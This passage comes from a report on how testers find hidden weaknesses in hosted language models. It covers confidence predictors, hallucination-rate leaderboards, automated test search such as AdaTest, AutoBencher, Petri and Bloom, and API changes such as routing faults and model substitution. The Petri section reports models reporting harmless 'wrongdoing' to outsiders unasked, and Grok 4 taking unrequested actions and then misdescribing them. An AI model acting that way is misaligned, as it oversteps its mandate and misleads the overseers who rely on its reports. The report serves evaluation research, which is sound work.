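That check used GPT-3.5 and HaluEval, a test about made-up facts, where the predictor reached only 0.589 with the probabilities the API returned, so there was little performance to lose. The samples also came from those probabilities, not from new requests. Real sampling would take 500 short requests per question (50 follow-ups asked ten times each), compared with ten for self-consistency.

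### Do follow-up questions work better?

The answer depends heavily on the model. These are the AUCs for Llama 3 70B, an open model, and GPT-4o mini:

| Test | Model | "Do you think your answer is correct?" | Agreement across ten answers | Semantic entropy | All follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
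| SQuAD (reading) | Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Code Contests (programming) | GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The follow-up questions worked much better than the other methods for Llama. For GPT-4o mini, they helped most on mathematics and code, but agreement across ten answers did slightly better on both sets of factual questions. Agreement was useless on code, probably because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

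The predictor's high scores for Llama on SQuAD may partly reflect formatting. The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so the predictor could have learned to recognise long or badly formatted replies.

When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-ups with unrelated sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest, the probability of "yes" still helped to predict correctness, though generally less well. The follow-ups therefore may not work by getting the model to assess itself. The predictor seems to use any regular difference in how the model responds after right and wrong answers, and that difference may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

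### Transfer to new questions

Sam and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B by training the predictor on one dataset and using it on another. On Natural Questions, the AUC was 0.95 after training on the same dataset and 0.90 after training on SQuAD. On SQuAD, it fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when the training data came from Natural Questions. Asking only whether the answer was correct scored 0.78, so the other follow-up questions lost almost all their advantage.

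This was a mild shift, since both datasets consist of factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. The study gives no such results for the GPT models, and none of its tests used a reasoning model.

A good AUC after transfer would not mean the predicted probabilities were right, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A predictor could rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still give an average probability of 90% on questions where accuracy was 60%. It would help in choosing which answers to check, but it would underestimate how far accuracy had fallen.

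### Are models less sure where they are less able?

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, provide evidence for and against this assumption. To detect resellers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, they looked for questions that a model answers in its own repeatable way. They compared new answers from four models with ones recorded earlier. On very obscure facts, the answers matched only 39% to 45% of the time, so repeated sampling would correctly signal doubt.

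On facts near the edge of a model's knowledge, 84% to 93% of the answers matched, and some of these stable answers were wrong. Fang and colleagues had selected the questions for stability, so the figures don't measure how common such errors are. Still, the results show that a tester can deliberately find repeatable errors, and that repetition is poor evidence of correctness on such facts.

Many OOD weaknesses could lead a model to give the same wrong answer consistently and with high confidence. A model that overlooks an instruction to use base 9 will answer that 27 + 62 is 89 every time, however the tester words the question. It may also report high confidence, because 89 is correct in base 10. The same can happen when a law changed after the training cutoff and the model repeats the old one. Consistency and reported confidence are therefore better suited to detecting cases where the model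 has no ready answer than cases where it has a familiar but wrong one.

### How often leading models guess

Refusing to answer is the most direct sign of doubt. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. Their company, Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

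incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. These are the rates from autumn 2026, with the GPT and Claude models at maximum reasoning effort and the Gemini models at high effort:

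| Model | Older questions, September | New version, October and November |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 4% |

The September comparison of the two OpenAI generations is from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the other September figures are from its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The October figures are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures from different versions are not comparable, because Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. The rate also depends on effort. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

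A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones) of 67. So it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Carbon answered only 58% correctly but about 5% incorrectly, so its refusals were a much better guide than Fable's to which questions it couldn't answer correctly.

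The test has no matched control, so these figures don't measure OOD weakness, but they show that the usefulness of refusals varies greatly between leading models. A tester who treated every attempted answer as correct would miss more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on this test but only about a tenth of Carbon's. A model that often guesses instead of refusing may still give different answers when asked again, so other signals could reveal its failures.

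### Agreement between models

Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can sometimes expose an error that the model repeats. In Fang and colleagues' tests, different models gave the same answer to the edge-of-knowledge questions only 44% to 79% of the time. Under some conditions, testers can also use agreement between models to estimate accuracy.

Christina Baek and colleagues (2022) showed how in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Where models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data lie on a straight line, Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no correct answers, so a tester can find the line in four steps:

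1. Give a group of models a marked set of familiar questions and an unmarked set of unfamiliar ones.
2. For every pair of models, calculate how often the two agree on each set.
3. Fit a line through the results:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on unfamiliar) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar) + b

4. Put a model's accuracy on the familiar questions into the same equation to predict its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

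The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 85% of familiar questions agree on 74% of unfamiliar ones, and pairs that agree on 95% of familiar questions agree on 89% of unfamiliar ones. The line then has slope a = 1 and intercept b = −0.4. On this line, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar questions should score about 81% on unfamiliar ones.

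The method fails when the accuracies do not follow a line. Baek and colleagues found that agreement usually doesn't follow a line in those cases either, which warns the tester. Shared errors are harder to detect. If every model overlooks the instruction to use base 9, they will all agree on 89, and the predicted accuracy will be far too high.

Such shared errors are common among language models. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of leaderboard results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

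The choice of models also affects whether a line appears. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Rahul Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model. Only copies whose final layer started from different random values reliably produced the line. A tester can't set those values in a hosted model and would have to use models from several companies instead. Saxena and colleagues found that models pretrained on different data could also produce the line, but they had fine-tuned all of those models on the same task. A tester should therefore first try the method on a shifted dataset that has an answer key.

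### Marking a small sample

None of these methods removes the need for some correct answers from the unfamiliar set, but they can help decide which replies to mark. Suppose the model gives the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 4,000 of the tenancy questions, and varies more on the other 1,000. The lawyer marks 100 random questions from each group and finds 90 correct in the stable group and 40 in the unstable one. The estimated accuracy is

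0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

with a standard error of 2.6 points. Marking 200 questions chosen at random from the whole set would have given 2.8 points, so sorting them first barely improves the overall estimate.

About 600 of the estimated 1,000 wrong answers are in the unstable group, where a tester would expect them. The other 400 are among the answers that the model repeated almost every time, so a tester who had the lawyer mark only the unstable answers would have missed them all.

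## How can testers find weaknesses they did not think to look for?

The tests described so far start from a guess that something specific, such as base 9, an altered alphabet or a new law, is unfamiliar to the model. A model can also fail on inputs that nobody suspected. To find these failures, testers can work through a list of everything a task requires, or use a second language model to search for inputs that the first one gets wrong. But a tester who looks in enough places will find some low scores by chance.

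### CheckList

Software engineers use the term behavioural testing for checking what a program does without reading its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language systems with a method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid whose rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, negation and the handling of names. The columns are three types of test, shown here for a system that labels text as positive, negative or neutral:

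- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. For instance, "I didn't love the food" should be negative.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its score more positive.

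The last two types are forms of metamorphic testing. Templates produce many examples at once by combining lists of negations, verbs and nouns.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests through the paid APIs of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. These are some of the failure rates for Google's service:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
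| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The rates are not evidence about today's language models, but the study also showed how an ordinary test can hide a weakness. BERT, an early language model that the researchers had trained on film reviews, correctly labelled 91.5% of the reviews containing a negation in a standard test set, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

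In a user study, 18 people spent two hours looking for faults in a version of BERT that detected duplicate questions. They worked in three groups of six, with these average results per person:

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

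The list accounted for most of the additional faults found, which suggests that the unguided testers mainly lacked ideas about where to look. The method also helped people who knew their system well. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial services found many faults that its own extensive testing had missed.

### A loop that moves towards failures

CheckList still depends on people to think of each test. Automated search gives much of that work to a language model, in a loop:

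1. One model, the proposer, writes a batch of tests.
2. The target model answers them through its API.
3. A person, an answer key or another model acts as the judge and scores the answers.
4. The proposer sees which tests came closest to failure, or failed, and writes more like them.

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built an early version, AdaTest, which used GPT-3 to propose tests. Each prompt contained about seven existing tests, usually with those nearest to failure towards the end, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 wrote 25 to 150 new tests, and AdaTest ran them and showed the user those most likely to be failures. The user kept the valid ones for the next round.

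In one session, the target correctly gave "This is not good" a 0% probability of being positive. As the user accepted further suggestions, the probability rose to 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The user could work towards this failure gradually because the target returned a confidence score. If a chat model returns only text, the tester needs a substitute, such as the share of ten repeated answers that are wrong.

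Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people without technical training tested a service that detects toxic comments, and found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as when they wrote tests by hand. They wrote tests by hand first, so some of this gain may have come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most.

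The number of failures a search finds does not show how often the model fails. CheckList had measured failure rates of 0% and 4% on two topics where AdaTest users later found many failures in the same service. Both results can be right, because CheckList's templates cover few sentence patterns and AdaTest users can collect dozens of examples of a rare failure.

### How AutoBencher chooses topics

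AdaTest looks for individual failures, whereas AutoBencher looks for whole topics on which models do badly. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, score each topic on three measures:

difficulty = 1 − highest accuracy of any model

separation = average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracies

The predicted accuracies come from the models' scores on existing benchmarks. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 40% on a topic. The difficulty is 0.10, and because the mean is 70%, the separation is 0.20. Novelty is 0 if the older benchmarks predicted the same order and 2 if they predicted the reverse. AutoBencher then looks for the topic with the highest value of

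novelty + β₁ · difficulty + β₂ · separation

The weights, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, bring the three terms to a similar scale.

In each of eight rounds, AutoBencher had GPT-4 propose five topics and write 50 questions on each. It gave GPT-4 one target model's accuracy on the earlier topics and instructed it to propose topics that would produce low accuracy. For factual subjects, GPT-4 took the questions and answers from Wikipedia articles that the target could not see. For mathematics, it wrote a program to calculate each answer. After the last round, AutoBencher applied the full formula to all the models' results to choose a topic, then generated a larger set of questions on it. A run cost about $15.

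Novelty resembles effective robustness and also misses a weakness that every model shares equally. Difficulty would reveal such a weakness, but it is also high for familiar topics that are hard. AutoBencher has no matched control, so a tester must still check whether unfamiliarity caused a low score.

Gemini Pro, then one of Google's leading models, fell from an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests to 16 on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. The much smaller OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8 to 2. These changes in rank may reflect small changes in accuracy, because the models' accuracies on AutoBencher's economics questions were on average only 2.6 points from their mean. A few questions could therefore move a model several places. The results date from 2024, and later Gemini models may not have this weakness.

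Li and colleagues report that their questions were harder than human-written ones in every domain. But in their figures, their multilingual questions have a difficulty of 0.113, compared with 0.606 for the human-written set. Either the figures contain a misprint or the search failed to find hard questions in that domain.

### Agents that investigate other models

Newer systems train a model specifically for the search or let a model hold long conversations with the target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, a study involving the non-profit laboratory Transluce. They trained an "investigator" model to write natural prompts that would lead the target to show a described behaviour, such as falsely claiming that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen.

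The investigator first learned to predict prompts from replies by training on ordinary exchanges in reverse. Further training rewarded prompts that made the desired reply more likely. With this reward alone, the investigator often learned to tell the target to repeat the desired text, which does not show what the target gets wrong. The researchers therefore also rewarded variety and fluent wording, and penalised strategies from earlier rounds.

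The method reached an 85% hallucination rate. This is the success rate of a search designed to cause false statements, so it does not show how often users would see them. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Training also requires the probability the target model assigns to a chosen reply, which many hosted models do not make available.

Transluce has also proposed a "propensity bound". According to its description in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound estimates a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a stated criterion. A lower limit can show that a behaviour is more than a single accident, but not that it is rare.

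Anthropic released a tool called Petri in October 2025 that works through ordinary APIs. The tester writes a "seed", a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the target model calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery, so that people can read the most striking transcripts.

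Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Some models, acting as agents in an invented company, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders when they had broad autonomy. They sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar story patterns, which would be similar to answering a base-9 sum in base 10. When Anthropic changed one condition at a time, the models tried to report less often if they had less autonomy or if the company's leaders were not involved.

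Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger run in January 2026, with 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1). In the transcripts, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. Each target received 1,086 scores, but all came from the same 181 scenarios. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly produce the behaviour.

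Bloom takes over once the tester knows which behaviour to measure. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. One agent studies a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
2. It invents many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. An agent plays out each scenario with the target until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 7 usually counts as showing the behaviour.

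Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The percentages measure how often a persistent agent brought out the behaviour, which may be much more often than it occurs in normal use. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with the third version of Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation organisation.

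### The worst of 50 topics

Searches make it easy to mistake chance for a weakness. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 50 topics, and a tester asks 20 questions about each. A topic scores 70% or less if the model makes at least six mistakes, which has a probability of only 1.125%. But the chance that this happens on at least one of the 50 topics is

1 − (1 − 0.01125)⁵⁰ ≈ 43%

The lowest of the 50 scores will be about 73% on average, so a tester who reports the worst topic would typically report a 17-point drop that does not exist.

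Testers can check an apparent weakness by measuring the topic again on fresh questions. With 200 new questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will usually score between 86% and 94%, while one with a true accuracy of 70% will usually score between 64% and 76%. Even a real weakness usually looks smaller the second time, because the lowest score in a search tends to be low partly by chance. AutoBencher's larger final set can serve as this second measurement if it excludes the 50 questions from the search.

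The new questions have to come from the description of the topic. If the proposer instead rewrites the questions the model got wrong, the second test will also be biased towards failure. The tester also needs a new set of familiar questions, since the model may have done unusually well on the matched control by luck. A tester who follows up five topics should correct for five comparisons when interpreting the new results.

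The same problem arises when a tester keeps changing one scenario until the model fails. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, call this circular analysis. They studied whether models act against their users' wishes, and typically found no cases with the first versions of their tests. They describe a researcher who adjusts a scenario involving a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Removing the threat may not have caused the drop, because the researcher had selected the version with the threat for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour.

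To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on random combinations of conditions and chose the model at random each time. The random choice of model matters for comparisons between models. If a tester picks questions because one model failed them, that model will look worse than others on those questions even if all are equally good. AutoBencher's topic search has this bias when it chooses topics based on a single model's mistakes. Petri's seeds may have it too, since Anthropic suggests trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily.

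### Wrong answer keys and unreliable judges

New questions do not help if the answers used for scoring are wrong. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's items, and in 7.2% of those on science. One science item is about what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct shellfish, during the Permian-Triassic extinction. The expected answer describes something that happened 10 million years earlier, so a model that answered correctly could be marked wrong.

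A small error rate in the key becomes a large share of the apparent failures. Suppose 5% of the expected answers are wrong, and the model answers 90% of the other questions correctly. Even if it gives the right answer to every question with a faulty key, it will appear to fail 14.5% of the time:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

About a third of these failures would be errors in the answer key. If the model's true error rate were only 2%, nearly three quarters would be. A person therefore has to check a larger share of the failures when the model is more accurate.

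AdaTest has a person review the tests that a language model proposes, because some have the wrong expected answer. GPT-3 once proposed a test in which "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the user rejected it. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a follow-up tool that added a "Not sure" option for tests whose right answer is debatable.

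A model acting as the judge can also miss errors. Language models share many errors, so the judge may accept a false answer that it would have given itself. The search then moves away from topics on which both models are weak. Judges from several companies reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. A calculation or a reliable document gives a more independent check, which is why AutoBencher uses programs for mathematics.

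Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether mathematics or code is correct, because the judge may not be capable enough. Bloom is better suited to behaviour that a reader can recognise. On 40 transcripts, the scores Claude Opus 4.1 gave had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had refined the instructions after studying mistakes made by that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

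### Blind spots in the search

A search can only find weaknesses in the kinds of input the proposer suggests. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics, and feedback on the target's accuracy only partly corrected this. AutoBencher also discarded factual topics whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 500,000 views. This filter keeps the benchmark relevant to many people but removes the obscure subjects most likely to be unfamiliar. A tester looking for OOD weakness should lower the threshold or replace it with topics from the intended use, such as the subject headings of a company's support requests.

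The model used for the search can change the result substantially. Gupta and colleagues had several models run the same scenarios on a target with a planted habit of becoming increasingly enthusiastic. The target scored only one point higher than an unmodified model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six points higher when the other models did. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the target had no such habit.

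When a search finds nothing, testers can run it on models with planted behaviours like this one as a positive control, to check whether it can detect a known problem. Bloom separated nine of ten such models from their unmodified versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed just as often. *AuditBench* (2026) also uses models with hidden behaviours, and runs its investigator agent 16 times for each target and set of tools because a single run can succeed or fail by luck. *AdaT²* (2026), which tests conversational agents on the limits of company policies, plants faults in the policies and counts how many its tests detect. It separately measures how many of the tests are valid and how reliable the verdicts are. A search that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones, which can be subtler or of a different kind.

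### Failures that are merely odd

Some confirmed failures have little practical importance. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a behaviour that appears in a carefully built scenario may show only that a sufficiently contrived prompt can make a model do almost anything. They recommend changing the supposed cause and measuring whether the behaviour changes with it. For example, if a model misreads a tenancy question written in archaic English, the tester can write many tenancy questions, each in both archaic and modern English. If accuracy is the same in both, the archaic wording was not the cause.

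People can also misjudge which inputs are realistic. In the AdaTest study of toxic comments, participants wrote political statements for their own side and for the other side. Reviewers judging statements for their own side were about twice as likely to say they might post one if its author shared their politics. Testers should therefore ask people who resemble the intended users to review the failures.

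If a failure requires a particular feature, such as archaic English, the tester can also check how common that feature is in a random sample of customers' questions. If none of 200 sampled questions contain it, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such questions do. The failure may still deserve attention if one wrong answer could do serious harm.

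## What can the interface change or hide during a test?

The provider's software processes each prompt before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the tester. It can change which model answers, what input that model receives and how much of its answer comes back. Testers usually attribute a wrong answer to the model named in the request, but the software may have caused it.

Suppose a tester asks a hosted model to add 27 and 62 in base 9. The request may first pass through a relay, a reseller that forwards prompts to the provider running the model. The provider looks up the requested model name, which may be an alias such as "latest" for the current version. It may add hidden instructions and run the prompt through a safety filter before a router chooses a model or a group of servers. The server may hold compressed weights, which are stored less precisely to save memory,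 and it processes the prompt in a batch with other customers' requests. Settings for reasoning effort and length affect when the model stops, and a second filter may check the reply. The software behind an endpoint, the address a provider offers for one named model, can change from week to week.

Each of these steps can produce a false OOD weakness or conceal a real one:

| What may intervene | How it can imitate an OOD weakness | How it can mask one |
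|---|---|---|
| Version alias | The name moves to a worse version before the unfamiliar questions run | The name moves to a better version before they run |
| Routing between models | Odd-looking prompts go to a weaker model | Hard prompts go to a stronger model than the one named |
| Compressed weights | Compression harms rare skills more than common ones | Compression lowers the familiar score too, which narrows the gap |
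| Hidden instructions | An order to be brief cuts out steps that only the unfamiliar task needs | The instructions supply a missing fact, such as today's date |
| Filters and refusals | A filter blocks a harmless cipher, and the tester counts an error | The tester leaves blocked questions out of the score |
| Reasoning effort | A low default leaves too little reasoning for the unfamiliar task | An automatic setting spends more effort on it, so accuracy stays level |
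| Output cap | The unfamiliar task needs a longer reply, which the cap cuts off | The cap cuts off familiar replies as well, so both scores are low |
| Arithmetic on shared servers | Random changes lower the unfamiliar score in a small test | Random changes raise it |

A fault that lowers the scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions by the same number of points doesn't change the gap between them. The main danger is a fault that affects one set more than the other, either because unusual prompts trigger it or because the tester ran the two sets at different times. Timing is the easier problem to fix, because the tester can send each familiar question and its unfamiliar counterpart close together, in random order and in separate conversations. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning, ran the methods it compared on the same day for this reason.

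### Changed names, settings and instructions

A model alias can be harmless if the tester records what it stands for. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that in July 2026 "gemini-flash-latest" meant Gemini 3.5 Flash and "deepseek-chat" meant DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and that neither changed during the study. The study also found that the Gemini model's hidden reasoning could use up the output cap.

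Using a precise version name is safer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Timothée Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company announced the switch publicly, but that a program still using the old name would have run without an error.

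Hidden instructions can differ between two runs even if the model is the same. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that a model's answers varied between runs but became identical once the researchers held the current date in its instructions constant.

Defaults in a harness can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and a fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Anthropic also added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem with that instruction, but in one of a broader set of evaluations run later, it lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic has reversed all three changes.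 They did not affect the API, so a tester using Claude Code as the harness could have seen a drop that a direct API test would not show.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes behind an API, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

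In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's programming score fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When a revised version of the study removed the extra text, the same replies showed a rise from 52% to 70%. Many readers had concluded from the fall that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, which distinguishes capability, which comes mostly from pretraining, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can easily change.

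The first version of the study had also asked only about prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In their view, both were guessing. The fall to 51.1% comes from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. That result is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while nearly all the composites in the range used by Chen and colleagues have such a factor, which makes many of them easy to recognise.

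Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. The instruction to think step by step raised its score by 24.4 points in March but made almost no difference in June, when its average reply was four characters long. A tester who ran familiar questions on the March version and unfamiliar ones on the June version could have mistaken this change alone for a large OOD weakness.

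In the same study, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the change was not random. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the small drop hid both new errors and new correct answers. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) studies the same effect in newer commercial models by sending each question repeatedly and comparing the model's chance of answering it correctly before and after an upgrade.

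### Faults on the provider's servers

Anthropic had three overlapping server faults in August and September 2025, which it explained in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. All three have since been fixed:

- A routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
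- A wrong setting occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, or obvious errors in code.
- A fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

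Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside tester would have struggled too. If misrouted replies had been 20 points less accurate, the total score would have fallen by only 3.2 points, even in the hour with the most misrouting. A test would need well over 1,000 questions to detect that drop reliably.

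The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If a tester put all the unfamiliar questions into one long conversation, a faulty server could have answered most of them, and those answers would not have been independent.

### Why identical requests get different replies

The same prompt can get different replies even when the temperature is zero and nothing is broken. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, and therefore on other customers' traffic. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as the source of variation between runs. When two tokens are almost tied, these small differences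 may change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

This variation can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that drawing a new sample of the same model's outputs was enough to do so. Over longer periods, results can also change because of updates that the provider may not announce. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4's prediction error on a materials science task, measured on several dates up to December 2025, differed from its average by up to 9%. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 19%.

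### Model Equality Testing

A tester can check for a change by rerunning a fixed set of questions, but accuracy is a coarse measure. Two models can both score 80% and write quite different replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies themselves. Their method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two collections could have come from the same source:

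1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect several replies to each from a trusted reference, with a temperature above zero.
2. Collect replies to the same prompts from the endpoint, with the same settings.
3. For any two replies to the same prompt, calculate their agreement, which is the share of positions at which they have the same token.
4. Combine the average agreements into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

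MMD = agreement within the reference + agreement within the endpoint − 2 × agreement between the two

5. Shuffle the replies between the two collections many times and recalculate. If the real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, report a difference.

Suppose two reference replies agree at 60% of positions on average, two endpoint replies at 64%, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 50%. The MMD is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24. If both collections came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

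Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models that they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that the text carries a hidden statistical pattern). With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when they stored the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, a mild form of compression. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%.

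In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 gave different distributions of replies from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would produce one or two such results. Some endpoints were further from the released weights than a completely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. A difference in wording does not show that an endpoint is less accurate, so a tester has to measure accuracy separately.

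Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check whether an API serves the same model as their local copy, using only one API reply per prompt. For each prompt, they generate many replies with the local copy, then score these and the API's reply by how highly the local copy ranks their tokens. If the models are the same, the API's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores, so clustering across prompts reveals a difference. The method can use ordinary prompts, which a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise as a test. But it requires a local copy of the model, so it cannot check a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

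### Border inputs

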